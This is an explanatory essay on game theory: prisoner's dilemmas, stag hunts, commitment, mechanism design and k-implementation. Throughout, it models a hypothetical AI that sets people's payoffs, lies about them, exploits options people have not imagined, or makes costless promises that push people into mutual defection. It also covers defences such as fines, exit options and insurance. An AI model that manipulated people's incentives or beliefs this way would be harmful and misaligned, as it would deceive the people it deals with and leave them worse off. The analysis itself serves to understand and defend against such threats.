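# Agents that set the payoffs: how an AI could put people in a prisoner's dilemma, and how game theory treats control of the game

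## Dilemmas and who sets their payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, each of two people does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for a bank robbery and hold them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner cares far more about their own freedom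 than about the other's. Tanya is therefore better off confessing whatever Cinque does. If Cinque stays silent, she goes free instead of serving a token sentence, and if Cinque confesses, she gets early parole instead of serving a long sentence. Cinque can reason the same way, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

The story has a third agent, the prosecutor, who decides what happens to the prisoners for each combination of silence and confession. Game theorists write these outcomes into a table, or matrix, with rows for one prisoner's choices and columns for the other's, but they leave out the prosecutor's choices. The legal scholars Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014), in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?*, call this figure a "third-party payoff administrator" and point out that he is hardly neutral, since he wants confessions.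 They quote the version in a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a district attorney lacks the evidence to convict on the main charge. The attorney influences every entry in that table. If both prisoners stay silent, he will book them on a trumped-up minor charge. If both confess, he will recommend less than the maximum sentence. If only one confesses, he will see that the confessor gets off lightly and the other gets the full sentence. Without those offers, the main result of confessing alone would be the confessor's own conviction.

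Suppose an AI system takes the prosecutor's place, and the prisoners are ordinary people, firms or governments. The logic of the table stays the same because it depends only on the payoffs, but the reach of whoever sets them may change. A prosecutor deals with a few suspects at a time, can offer only what the law allows, and has to guess what each suspect wants. A very capable AI might deal with many people at once, affect more of what they care about, and predict their responses better. But it might lack the official power to deliver on its offers, which is what makes a prosecutor's offer worth considering.

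The possibility of an AI putting people in a prisoner's dilemma raises three questions. How does game theory model an agent that can change a game, when the standard payoff table leaves that agent out? What can such an agent achieve, and what must it give up to do so? Could an AI do this to people, and would it?

### One matrix

A game in this sense has players, who make choices, as well as strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for choosing. When all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is just one of the available options. A payoff is a number that shows where an outcome ranks in a player's preferences, given everything that player cares about. In each cell of the matrix below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. "Cooperate" means staying loyal to the other player (by staying silent, in the story), and "defect" means turning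 against them.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. A player who defects alone gets the temptation payoff (5), and one who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff (0). Each player gets the reward (3) if both cooperate and the punishment (1) if both defect. Any symmetric game with two players and two options is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation payoff is higher than the reward, the reward is higher than the punishment, and the punishment is higher than the sucker's payoff.

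If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is at least as good as every other strategy whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. Defection is also dominant for Column, who faces the same payoffs.

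The other central idea is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes where only one player defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Joint defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

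In this matrix, dominance and equilibrium pick out the same cell. Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs to see that defection is dominant, but if a prediction rests on equilibrium alone, Row must also have some idea of what Column will do. An outsider who wants a reliable result therefore has reason to prefer dominance. With one round and two options, only the order of each player's payoffs matters, so a temptation of 500 leads to the same prediction as a temptation of 5, and nobody has to compare Row's payoffs with Column's.

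Payoffs can change while prison sentences stay the same. Suppose Row would feel so bad about betraying a loyal partner that doing so gives Row a payoff of 2 instead of 5. Row now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, although the prosecutor's offer has not changed. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García discuss a prisoner of this kind, whose values make him unlikely to accept any plea bargain, and they treat those values as factors outside the model. Under the definition of payoff above, the values belong inside the model. Either way, a prosecutor controls sentences, and controls payoffs only to the extent that prisoners care about sentences. The same limit would apply to an AI.

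### The stag hunt

If both players have Row's scruples, the temptation payoff falls to 2 on each side and the matrix becomes a different game.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a fable drawn from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does, so joint cooperation and joint defection are both Nash equilibria. Both players prefer joint cooperation.

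A stag hunt can still go wrong if the players mistrust each other. With the numbers above, a player should cooperate only if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harsher example, in which hunters get 4 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. The chance of cooperation then has to be above 75%, so a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to stay or leave should hunt hare. Reassurance that the other will cooperate helps in a stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is useless or worse, because a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and only 1 if the other defects.

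Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, think the stag hunt is a better model of real cooperation problems than the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium and so no solution. How often people face each game is an empirical question. But the two matrices differ only in the temptation payoff, so an agent that can change payoffs can easily turn either game into the other. Raising the temptation payoff from 2 to 5 turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and lowering it back to 2 restores the stag hunt.

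Changing one player's payoffs can be enough to make both players defect. If Row's temptation is 5 while Column's stays at 2, defection is dominant for Row but not for Column, who does better by cooperating if Row cooperates. But if Column knows Row's payoffs and expects Row to act on them, Column expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Column defects too and both get 1.

### Where the dilemma came from

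The payoff matrix of the prisoner's dilemma is older than the story about prisoners. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians studied military strategy, and they wanted a hard test of Nash's equilibrium idea. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which favored the column player. If both players cooperated, Row earned half a cent and Column earned one cent per round. If both defected, Row earned nothing and Column earned half a cent. If only one defected, the defector earned one cent as Row or two cents as Column, and the other player lost one cent.

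If both players had defected in every round, as the equilibrium predicts, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Row cooperated in 68 rounds and Column in 78. Those counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

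Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. Nash disagreed. He wrote to them that a hundred rounds with the same partner amount to one long game in which each player can react to the other's moves, and that one should expect a good deal of cooperation in such a game. One pair of colleagues playing for small change could not settle the matter, but Roth reports that later experimenters have many times found the same pattern of play, well short of full cooperation and far from the equilibrium.

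The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners in May 1950, for a lecture to psychologists at Stanford. In his one-page handout, a man who confesses alone gets a reward of one unit and his silent partner is fined two. If both confess, each is fined one, and if neither does, both go free. The payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −2, in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook.

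The economist Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether Flood and Dresher, who had the matrix, or Tucker, who had the story, should count as the discoverer of the prisoner's dilemma. In both the experiment and the story, somebody outside the game chose the payoffs. Flood and Dresher chose them in the experiment, and a fictional prosecutor chose them in Tucker's lecture.

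In many dilemmas, nobody set the payoffs. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help at harvest, but whoever helps first has no assurance of help in return, so each works alone and both lose their crops. Their payoffs came from the seasons. Finding people in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore no evidence that anyone put them there.

### Player, designer, designing player

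An agent can have one of three roles in relation to a game. A player, like Tanya or Cinque, chooses among options whose payoffs it cannot change. A designer, like the prosecutor, can change the payoffs of a game it does not play in. A designing player plays the game and can also change the payoffs, both its own and those of the other players. For example, a firm is a designing player if it can promise to pay a competitor to stay out of a market.

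An agent can have a stake in the result without being any of these. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, the service is only as good as the weaker part, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 each agent gets 9, but one of them can get 10 by dropping to 6. The undercutting continues down to 0 and 0, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. People suffer from this outcome, but they are bystanders in this game. They would become designers if they could remove the bonus.

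An AI in the prosecutor's place would be a designer as long as its own actions were not part of the game. In many imaginable cases it would be a designing player, because it would trade with the people concerned, compete with them or depend on them. A designing player still has a move to make after changing the payoffs, and by then it may prefer a different move from the one it announced. Others can rely on it fully only if it has made a commitment, meaning a promise or threat that it can no longer withdraw and that they know about.

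The positions also depend on what one counts as part of the game. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García describe the prosecutor as bargaining with each prisoner in turn by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In that description, he moves first in a larger three-player game, and the familiar matrix shows the game that remains after his move.

### Three ways to change a dilemma

Raising the temptation payoff from 2 to 5 changes what an outcome is actually worth to someone. An agent can also keep the payoffs the same and change what people believe the payoffs are, or change which situation people end up in.

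False beliefs can lead both players to defect even when the real payoffs don't change. Suppose that in the stag hunt with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, someone falsely persuades each player that the other's temptation payoff is 5. Defection would be dominant for a player with those payoffs, so Row expects Column to defect, and defects to get 1 instead of 0. Column does the same. Each then sees the other defect as expected, and has no reason to doubt the lie.

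Changing what people know can also do good. Rasmusen cites a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jeremy Bulow to reform campaign finance by keeping donors anonymous. The players, their options and their payoffs stay the same, but politicians who can't tell who gave them money can't favour those donors in return. The proposal hides what people have done rather than changing their view of the payoffs, but it still works by changing what people know.

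The prosecutor also shapes the situation itself by using separate cells, which stop the prisoners from making a deal with each other. It also matters whether players can stay out of the game. Suppose the original 5, 3, 1, 0 matrix has a third option, staying out, and both players get 2 whenever either takes it. Defection is then no longer dominant, since staying out against a defector yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Joint defection stops being an equilibrium, and both staying out becomes one. An agent that removes this option restores the dilemma and leaves each player with 1, without changing any of the four original payoffs. Players can also benefit from removing options themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which two sides take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before taking the next step.

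The distinction between these methods depends partly on how one describes the game, because closing an exit has the same effect as leaving it open and attaching a ruinous penalty to it. The methods differ more in what it takes to undo them. People who defect because of a lie about each other's payoffs can cooperate once they learn the truth, if they also come to trust each other. In a real prisoner's dilemma with no way out, defection remains each person's dominant strategy even if everyone understands the game perfectly.

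## How game theory represents an agent that can change the game

Classical game theory treats an agent that can change the payoffs as a player in a larger game. If a prosecutor or an AI can alter the payoffs, a complete description of the situation has to include altering them as one of that agent's moves. The larger game has its own payoffs, which never change.

This way of modelling, which the economist Peter Hammond traces to work by John von Neumann in 1928, assumes that one game describes the whole situation and that all the players know its structure. The game is a tree in which each fork is a player's choice or a chance event, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines noncooperative games as those with no outside mechanism for enforcing agreements or commitments. So if two people can sign a binding contract, or an AI can attach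 a reward to betrayal, the theorist has to include the signing or the rewarding as a move in the tree.

### An AI that picks the game

Suppose an AI earns 1 for each of two people who defects, and cares about nothing else. It moves first and chooses which of two games the people will play. One is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other is a harmless game in which cooperation is dominant:

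| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The people see which game they are in and then choose at the same time. Game theorists predict the outcome with backward induction. They start with the last choices in the tree, work out what rational players would do there, and use the results to determine the earlier choices. In the dilemma both people defect, so the AI earns 2 and each person gets 1. In the harmless game both cooperate, so the AI earns nothing and each person gets 3. The AI therefore picks the dilemma. It would do the same if it earned only a hundredth as much per defector, because in this example it gives up nothing by picking the dilemma.

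Nash equilibrium alone does not give this prediction. Suppose both people plan to cooperate whichever game they face. The AI then earns nothing from either game, so it loses nothing by picking the harmless one. If it does, neither person can gain by changing plans, because their plans for the dilemma are never used. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, but it depends on both people planning to cooperate in the dilemma, when each would defect if they were actually in it.

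Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965 to rule out such plans. His Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten, 1994), defines a subgame as what remains of a game after a given history of play. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' plans are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. The dilemma is a subgame here, and the planned cooperation is not an equilibrium in it. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the AI picks the dilemma and both people defect.

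This claim is about rational players, and real ones may behave differently. When people play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But Selten reports that experienced subjects cooperate until shortly before the end. An AI that relied on backward induction would overestimate how often those people defect.

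Now let the two people move before the AI does. They can bind themselves to a fine of 3 for defecting, which somebody outside the game will collect. The fine changes the dilemma to this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant in the dilemma and remains dominant in the harmless game. The AI earns nothing whichever game it picks, each person gets 3, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would work. A fine of 1.5 would be too small, because defecting on a cooperator would still yield 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating. There would then be equilibria in which one person defects and the other cooperates.

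The two people may fail to agree to the fine, even if it takes effect only when both sign. Signing is then dominant for each of them, since it can raise their payoff from 1 to 3 and can never lower it. But there is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither signs, because one signature alone changes nothing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a similar defence against blackmail. A severe and certain penalty for paying a blackmailer protects potential victims, because giving in becomes worse for them than refusing. He adds that the blackmailer may get around this by offering to pay the victim's fine. The AI in the example would lose by doing this, because it would pay 3 to earn 1, but an AI that earned more than 3 per defector would gain.

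### Control of one's own options

The fine works because the two people make one of their own options worse. Schelling describes commitments, threats and promises in the same way, as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of their own payoffs. This is one example of what he calls a strategic move, which influences someone else's choice by changing what that person expects the player to do.

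He works through an example in which Column chooses first, between left and right, and Row then chooses between top and bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Column goes left, Row's best reply is top, and if Column goes right, Row's best reply is bottom. Column prefers 5 to 2 and goes left, so Row gets 2. Now suppose Row can first attach a penalty of 5 to playing top. Row will then play bottom whatever Column does, so Column would get 1 by going left and 2 by going right, and goes right. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty. As Schelling remarks, Row's first move is in effect a choice among three games: the original, one in which Row is committed to top, and one in which Row is committed to bottom. The AI in the earlier example also chose among games, but it changed other people's payoffs, while Row changes only Row's own.

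Schelling wrote out the larger game as a matrix with 12 rows and 8 columns and reached the same solution by striking out dominated strategies. But he doubted that anyone could learn much about threats and commitments from such a matrix, because it doesn't show the timing, communication and means of enforcement that make them work. He also calculated that a game with three options per player and a chance for each to make commitments would need a matrix with more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns. That size is a good argument against using a matrix, but a weak one against the larger-game view, because the same game is fairly easy to analyse as a tree.

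In economics, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits to a strategy before the others respond. A leader can gain even by committing to a strategy that is worse for it than another whatever the follower does. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives an example in which the row player gets 1 from top and 0 from bottom if the column player goes left, and 3 from top and 2 from bottom if the column player goes right. Top is dominant, so the column player expects it and goes left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to bottom, the column player does better by going right, and the row player gets 2. The column player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Leadership doesn't always harm the follower, though. In an example from *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024), commitment raises the leader's payoff from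 2 to 3 and leaves the follower no worse off.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a simple commitment to cooperate is useless, since the other player will defect and take 5. A conditional commitment, which Harrenstein and colleagues also study, does help. If Row can commit to cooperating if Column cooperates and defecting if Column defects, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. Two people whom an AI has put in a dilemma could therefore get out of it without a fine if one of them could make this commitment and prove it to the other.

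Giving something to another player can also harm that player. In one of Schelling's examples, Row would get 1 and Column 10 if neither could promise anything. Row then guarantees to pay Column 2 if a certain outcome occurs. The guarantee makes Column willing to go along with a choice that Row could not safely make before. Row then gets 8 and Column gets 3, so Column would prefer Row to be unable to make the offer.

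Moving first also has a disadvantage. Van Damme and Hurkens studied players who can choose when to move. A player who commits early forces the other to respond, but gives up the chance to respond to the other's move. A decision can also count as an earlier move because it takes longer to change. Selten points to a model in which firms choose their production capacity before their prices. Firms can set prices at any time, but capacity takes longer to change, so each firm treats capacity as given when it sets a price. He proved that an equilibrium of such a staged game remains an equilibrium when players make all their decisions in every period and the earlier-stage decisions take longer to come into force. By this reasoning, an AI that fixed workers' bonuses for a year would move before workers who decide each day how hard to work. If it could revise the bonuses after seeing the day's work,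 it would move after them, and they would have to guess what it would do.

### Games that lead to other games

An AI might also steer people through a series of situations until they reach a dilemma. A stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can model this. The players are always in one of several states, each with its own payoffs. In each round they choose, receive their payoffs, and then move to another state or stay where they are. The odds of each next state depend on the current state and the choices they just made. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists for two players with opposed interests, and later work extended this to any number of players with any interests. In these equilibria, each player's choice depends only on the current state.

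*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* includes a simple case with two states, both of them prisoner's dilemmas. A cooperator loses 1 and gives the other player a benefit, which is larger in one state than in the other. Suppose the benefit is 3 in the better state, and the players are in that state in the next round only if both have just cooperated. If both cooperate there, each gets 2 per round. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 once but sends both players to the worse state, and if both defect from then on, each gets nothing in later rounds. Patient players can therefore cooperate indefinitely even though every round is a prisoner's dilemma, because the threat of the worse state deters defection, as the fine did earlier.

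In that case the players' choices determine where they go next. If an AI controls the transitions, their choices may have no such effect. The AI's policy is then a rule for each state that determines where people go from there, and "steering people into a dilemma" means following a policy that keeps them in states where defection is dominant. In the related turn-based games that *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses what to do there. The first state belongs to the AI in this way, because it picks the game, but the states that follow belong to the two people jointly.

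Suppose the people begin in the harmless game, and the AI can give up 3 units of payoff to move them permanently to the dilemma. It earns nothing per round if it leaves them alone and 2 per round if it moves them, so it is ahead by the second round of the dilemma. Any AI that cares enough about later rounds will move them. If the people's choices never affect which state comes next, and each person responds only to the current state, then later rounds give them no reason to cooperate. People who remember what others did can do better, because they can punish a defector in later rounds even if the state never changes. An AI that can make the next state depend on people's choices can also move them to a better state after they defect.

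### Designers that people can refuse

Economists usually study agents that set payoffs under the name of mechanism design. Mishra and colleagues describe its aim as modifying a game so that it leads to a desired social outcome or desired behaviour. The designer of an auction, for example, chooses the rules, and the bidders play the resulting game. The designer typically doesn't know how much each bidder values the item, but a good mechanism works without this information. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder's dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. Harrenstein and colleagues note that one can see a mechanism as a set of commitments. If the auctioneer could look at the bids and then charge the winner more, honest bidding would no longer be dominant.

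Mechanism design usually assumes that the designer has a known aim, such as revenue or the common good, and that people can refuse to take part. Both assumptions are less safe when the designer is an AI. If people can refuse, the designer has to offer them at least as much as they would get by staying out, which can greatly limit the harm. If staying out gives each person 2, as in the earlier example, the AI gains nothing from the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because mutual defection would give each person only 1. It could still use a milder dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2.5 and 0, in which defecting is dominant even when people can stay out. Both people would take part and defect, and each would get 2.5. That is 0.5 less than they would get by cooperating, compared with 2 less in the original dilemma.

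Prisoners in separate cells have no such right. People who do have it may fail to use it because they don't realise that anyone is setting their payoffs. Knowing the AI's aim matters mainly before the AI acts. In the example of the fine, the two people can protect themselves only if they foresee that the AI will pick the dilemma. Once they are in the dilemma, they can see their payoffs and don't need to know why the AI chose those payoffs.

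Mechanisms can also protect people. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Secrecy is compulsory, so voters cannot prove how they voted. They can't sell their votes, but nobody can usefully threaten them either, because any punishment would be unrelated to how they voted. An AI that wanted to reward people for defecting would face the same obstacle if it couldn't find out who had defected.

### Changing payoffs and changing beliefs

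A payoff can influence a choice only if the player knows or believes something about it. Ordinary game matrices and trees leave this dependence implicit. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents a diagram, called a causal game, that shows it. Arrows run from chance events, choices and payoffs to whatever they affect. In the fuller version, each of these items also has a node for the rule behind it, such as the rule that determines a payoff or the rule by which a player chooses. If a player's best way of choosing depends on a payoff rule, an arrow runs from the payoff rule to the player's rule for choosing.

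Hammond and colleagues use this diagram to distinguish two kinds of intervention. If players learn of a change before they settle on a strategy, they can adapt to it, so in effect they knowingly play a slightly different game. If the change comes afterwards, one has to solve the original game and then alter the results. For example, two people in the 3, 2, 1, 0 stag hunt trust each other and cooperate. If an AI secretly raises the temptation payoff from 2 to 5 after they have made up their minds, both still cooperate and each gets 3. If it announces the change beforehand, both defect, whether or not the announcement is true.

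Mishra and colleagues extended the method to changes that only some of the players can see. In one of their examples, which comes close to the case of a malicious AI, a "sadistic game designer" wants two prisoners, Alice and Bob, to spend as long as possible in jail. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. The designer can raise the sentence for joint defection from two years each to just under five. Defection stays dominant, so the prisoners defect whether or not they know about the change.

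The designer can also do harm by offering a reward. It can tell Alice, but not Bob, that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate, whether or not this is true. Alice now sees two equilibria, joint cooperation and joint defection, and Mishra and colleagues assume that she picks either strategy with equal probability. Bob still defects, which raises the expected total from four years in jail to four and a half. This result is fragile because defecting is never worse for Alice, even with the reward. If Bob cooperated, she would go free either way, and if he defected, she would do better by defecting too. She would also defect if she knew that Bob had not heard the offer. The deception works only if Alice is both misinformed about Bob and careless about her own payoffs, whereas a harsher sentence for joint defection works on anyone.

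### Moves that nobody has listed

The classical answer requires a complete list of the designer's possible moves, and the players must know that list. If several agents can change payoffs, each may also want to change what the others can do, and the list may have no obvious end. Even with a single designer, it is doubtful that the players know every possible move when the designer is an AI much more capable than they are, because it might have options they have never thought of.

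Suppose the two people have agreed on a fine of 3, which protects them against the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma. The AI turns out to have a third game available that they didn't know about, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and −5. With the fine, defecting against a cooperator yields 4, while cooperating yields 3. Defecting against a defector yields −2, while cooperating yields −5. Defection is dominant again, so both people defect and each ends up with −2, which is worse than the 1 they would each have had without the fine.

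Game theorists have a standard method, developed by John Harsanyi, for cases where players are unsure what game they are in. It treats this uncertainty as uncertainty about a chance event at the start of the game tree. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) discusses Harsanyi's contributions along with those of Nash and Selten. In this example, chance first decides whether the AI has the third game. The AI learns the result, while the people know only the probability. This again gives one large game that everybody knows and that can be solved in the usual way. If one treats the payoffs as amounts that can be averaged, the fine of 3 is better than no fine only if the probability that the AI has the third game is below 40%. A fine of 7 is better still, since it makes cooperation dominant in all three games and nobody has to pay it.

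This reply works for options that people consider unlikely, but not for options that have never occurred to them. They can't assign a probability to a game they haven't imagined, and a fine of 7 would also fail against a dilemma with a high enough temptation payoff and a low enough sucker's payoff. Models of unawareness deal with this by replacing the single shared tree with a separate tree for each player. A player's tree may lack some of the moves, and each player also has a view of what the other players' trees look like. An AI with the full tree could know that the people's trees leave out the third game, predict that they will choose a fine of 3, and take advantage of it. When the AI makes its unexpected move, the people have to form a new model of the game, and the usual rules for revising probabilities don't specify how.

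People can also suspect that they are missing something, which a theorist can represent by adding a move to their game tree for "something we haven't thought of", with a guess about how bad it would be. That may be enough to justify precautions that don't depend on listing the AI's moves, such as making defection impossible instead of fining it, or keeping a way out that the AI can't close. But how well the precautions work depends on the guess, and the theory doesn't ensure that the guess is accurate.

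Someone who knows all the moves can therefore still describe the situation as one larger game, even when some players are unaware of some moves. That description is less useful to people who know only some of the moves, and they are at the greatest disadvantage when they try to protect themselves in advance.

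## An outsider who changes payoffs by making promises

An agent without a prosecutor's legal power to change sentences may still be able to change payoffs by promising money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003), in *K-Implementation*, study a designer whose only power is to make such promises. Before play, it announces how much it will pay each player for each outcome. It can't take money from anyone, change the rules, remove options or force anyone to act.

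The designer has to observe what each player chooses, and the players have to be sure it will pay what it owes. Beyond that, Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that nobody uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The players don't need to predict what the others will do.

In their opening example, two people each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as a communication line. Sharing a provider halves its value to each of them.

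| | Column uses fast | Column uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Row uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer wants Row and Column to use different providers. It promises to pay Row 10 if both choose the fast one, and Column 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now dominant for Row, who gets 13 instead of 4 if Column chooses the fast one, and 6 instead of 2 if Column chooses the slow one. The slow provider is dominant for Column, who gets 4 instead of 3 if Row chooses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if Row chooses the slow one. So Row chooses the fast provider, Column chooses the slow one, and the designer doesn't have to pay either of them.

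A promise can work even if the designer never has to pay it, so Monderer and Tennenholtz measure the implementation cost by what the designer may owe after the players respond. A k-implementation is a set of promises that brings about what the designer wants and never costs the designer more than k.

### The price of one outcome

Suppose the designer wants one particular outcome. If everyone else plays their part in it, a player may still have an option that pays more than the one the designer wants. The difference is that player's best gain from deviating. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the implementation cost of an outcome is the sum of these gains over all the players. With two players:

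cost = (Row's best payoff against Column's part − Row's payoff at the outcome) + (Column's best payoff against Row's part − Column's payoff at the outcome)

The designer can't pay less than this. A player's part is dominant only if it is at least as good as every other option when the others play their parts, so the payment at the chosen outcome must cover the most the player could gain by deviating. Rewarding the player's other options would only increase the payment required.

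The designer also doesn't need to pay more. In every other cell where the player does their part, somebody else has not done theirs. In those cells, the designer can promise the player enough to make doing their part the best choice, and strictly better in at least one. Once the designer has made such promises to every player, everyone does their part, so it never has to pay for those cells.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gains 2 by deviating from joint cooperation, so bringing about joint cooperation costs the outsider 4. In the stag hunt with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, nobody gains by deviating from joint defection, so bringing it about costs nothing. In the harmless game where cooperation was dominant, each player gets 0 at joint defection and would get 1 by switching to cooperation, so joint defection costs 2. An AI that earned 1 for each defector would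 earn 2 and pay 2 if it had to buy their defection this way, so it would only break even.

These gains are all zero at a Nash equilibrium and at no other outcome. A designer with perfect credit can therefore pick any Nash equilibrium of the base game, good or bad, and make each player's part in it dominant without paying anything. It would have to pay to do the same for any other outcome.

### Two people who hold out

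Suppose a designer wants two people to give in to a demand. If both hold out, each gets 10. If both give in, each gets 1. If only one gives in, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0.

| | Column holds out | Column gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds out** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **Row gives in** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt in which holding out takes little trust, because a player does better by holding out if the other is more than 10% likely to do the same. The designer now promises 10 extra to anyone who gives in while the other holds out.

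| | Column holds out | Column gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds out** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **Row gives in** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Giving in yields 11 instead of 10 if the other person holds out, and 1 instead of 0 if the other gives in, so both people give in and get 1 each. The designer pays nothing, because it owes money only if exactly one of them gives in. It can cause this harm without paying because both giving in was already a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The base game also had a much better equilibrium, in which both hold out and get 10 each, but the promise removed it.

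If holding out alone gave a player 2 instead of 0, both players giving in would not be an equilibrium of the base game, and the designer would also have to pay each player 1 when both gave in. The designer would still spend only 2 in total to reduce each player's payoff from 10 to 2.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call reliability the designer's only source of power. In the hold-out example, a player who expects the other to hold out gains by giving in only if the designer is more than 90% likely to pay. But as long as both give in, only their belief matters, so a designer that couldn't afford to pay 10 would do just as well if both players thought it could.

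The designer also depends on the players being rational. If the two players make different choices, it owes 10. The pair in Flood and Dresher's experiment made different choices in 26 of their 100 rounds and both defected in only 14. That was a repeated game with other payoffs, but if players in the hold-out game behaved the same way, the designer would pay an average of 2.6 per round and get what it wanted in only 14% of rounds.

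The promise works only if the players can't make a binding agreement of their own. If both agree to a fine of 2 for giving in, holding out becomes dominant. Players who can share money could also exploit a designer that promises too much. If it promised 30 instead of 10, Row could give in, collect 31 in total and hand half to Column. Each would then have 15.5, more than the 10 each gets if both hold out. This is worthwhile for any promise above 19.

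A second designer could protect the players just as cheaply, because both players holding out is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. If it promised 2 as insurance to anyone who holds out alone, holding out would be dominant and the insurer would pay nothing. If the first designer then promised 10 for giving in alone, neither option would be dominant, and making both players give in would cost it another 2. With insurance of 10, the extra cost would be 18, and each player would still end up with 10. But the insurer takes a risk, because with both promises in place there are equilibria in which one player gives in, the other holds out, and both designers have to pay.

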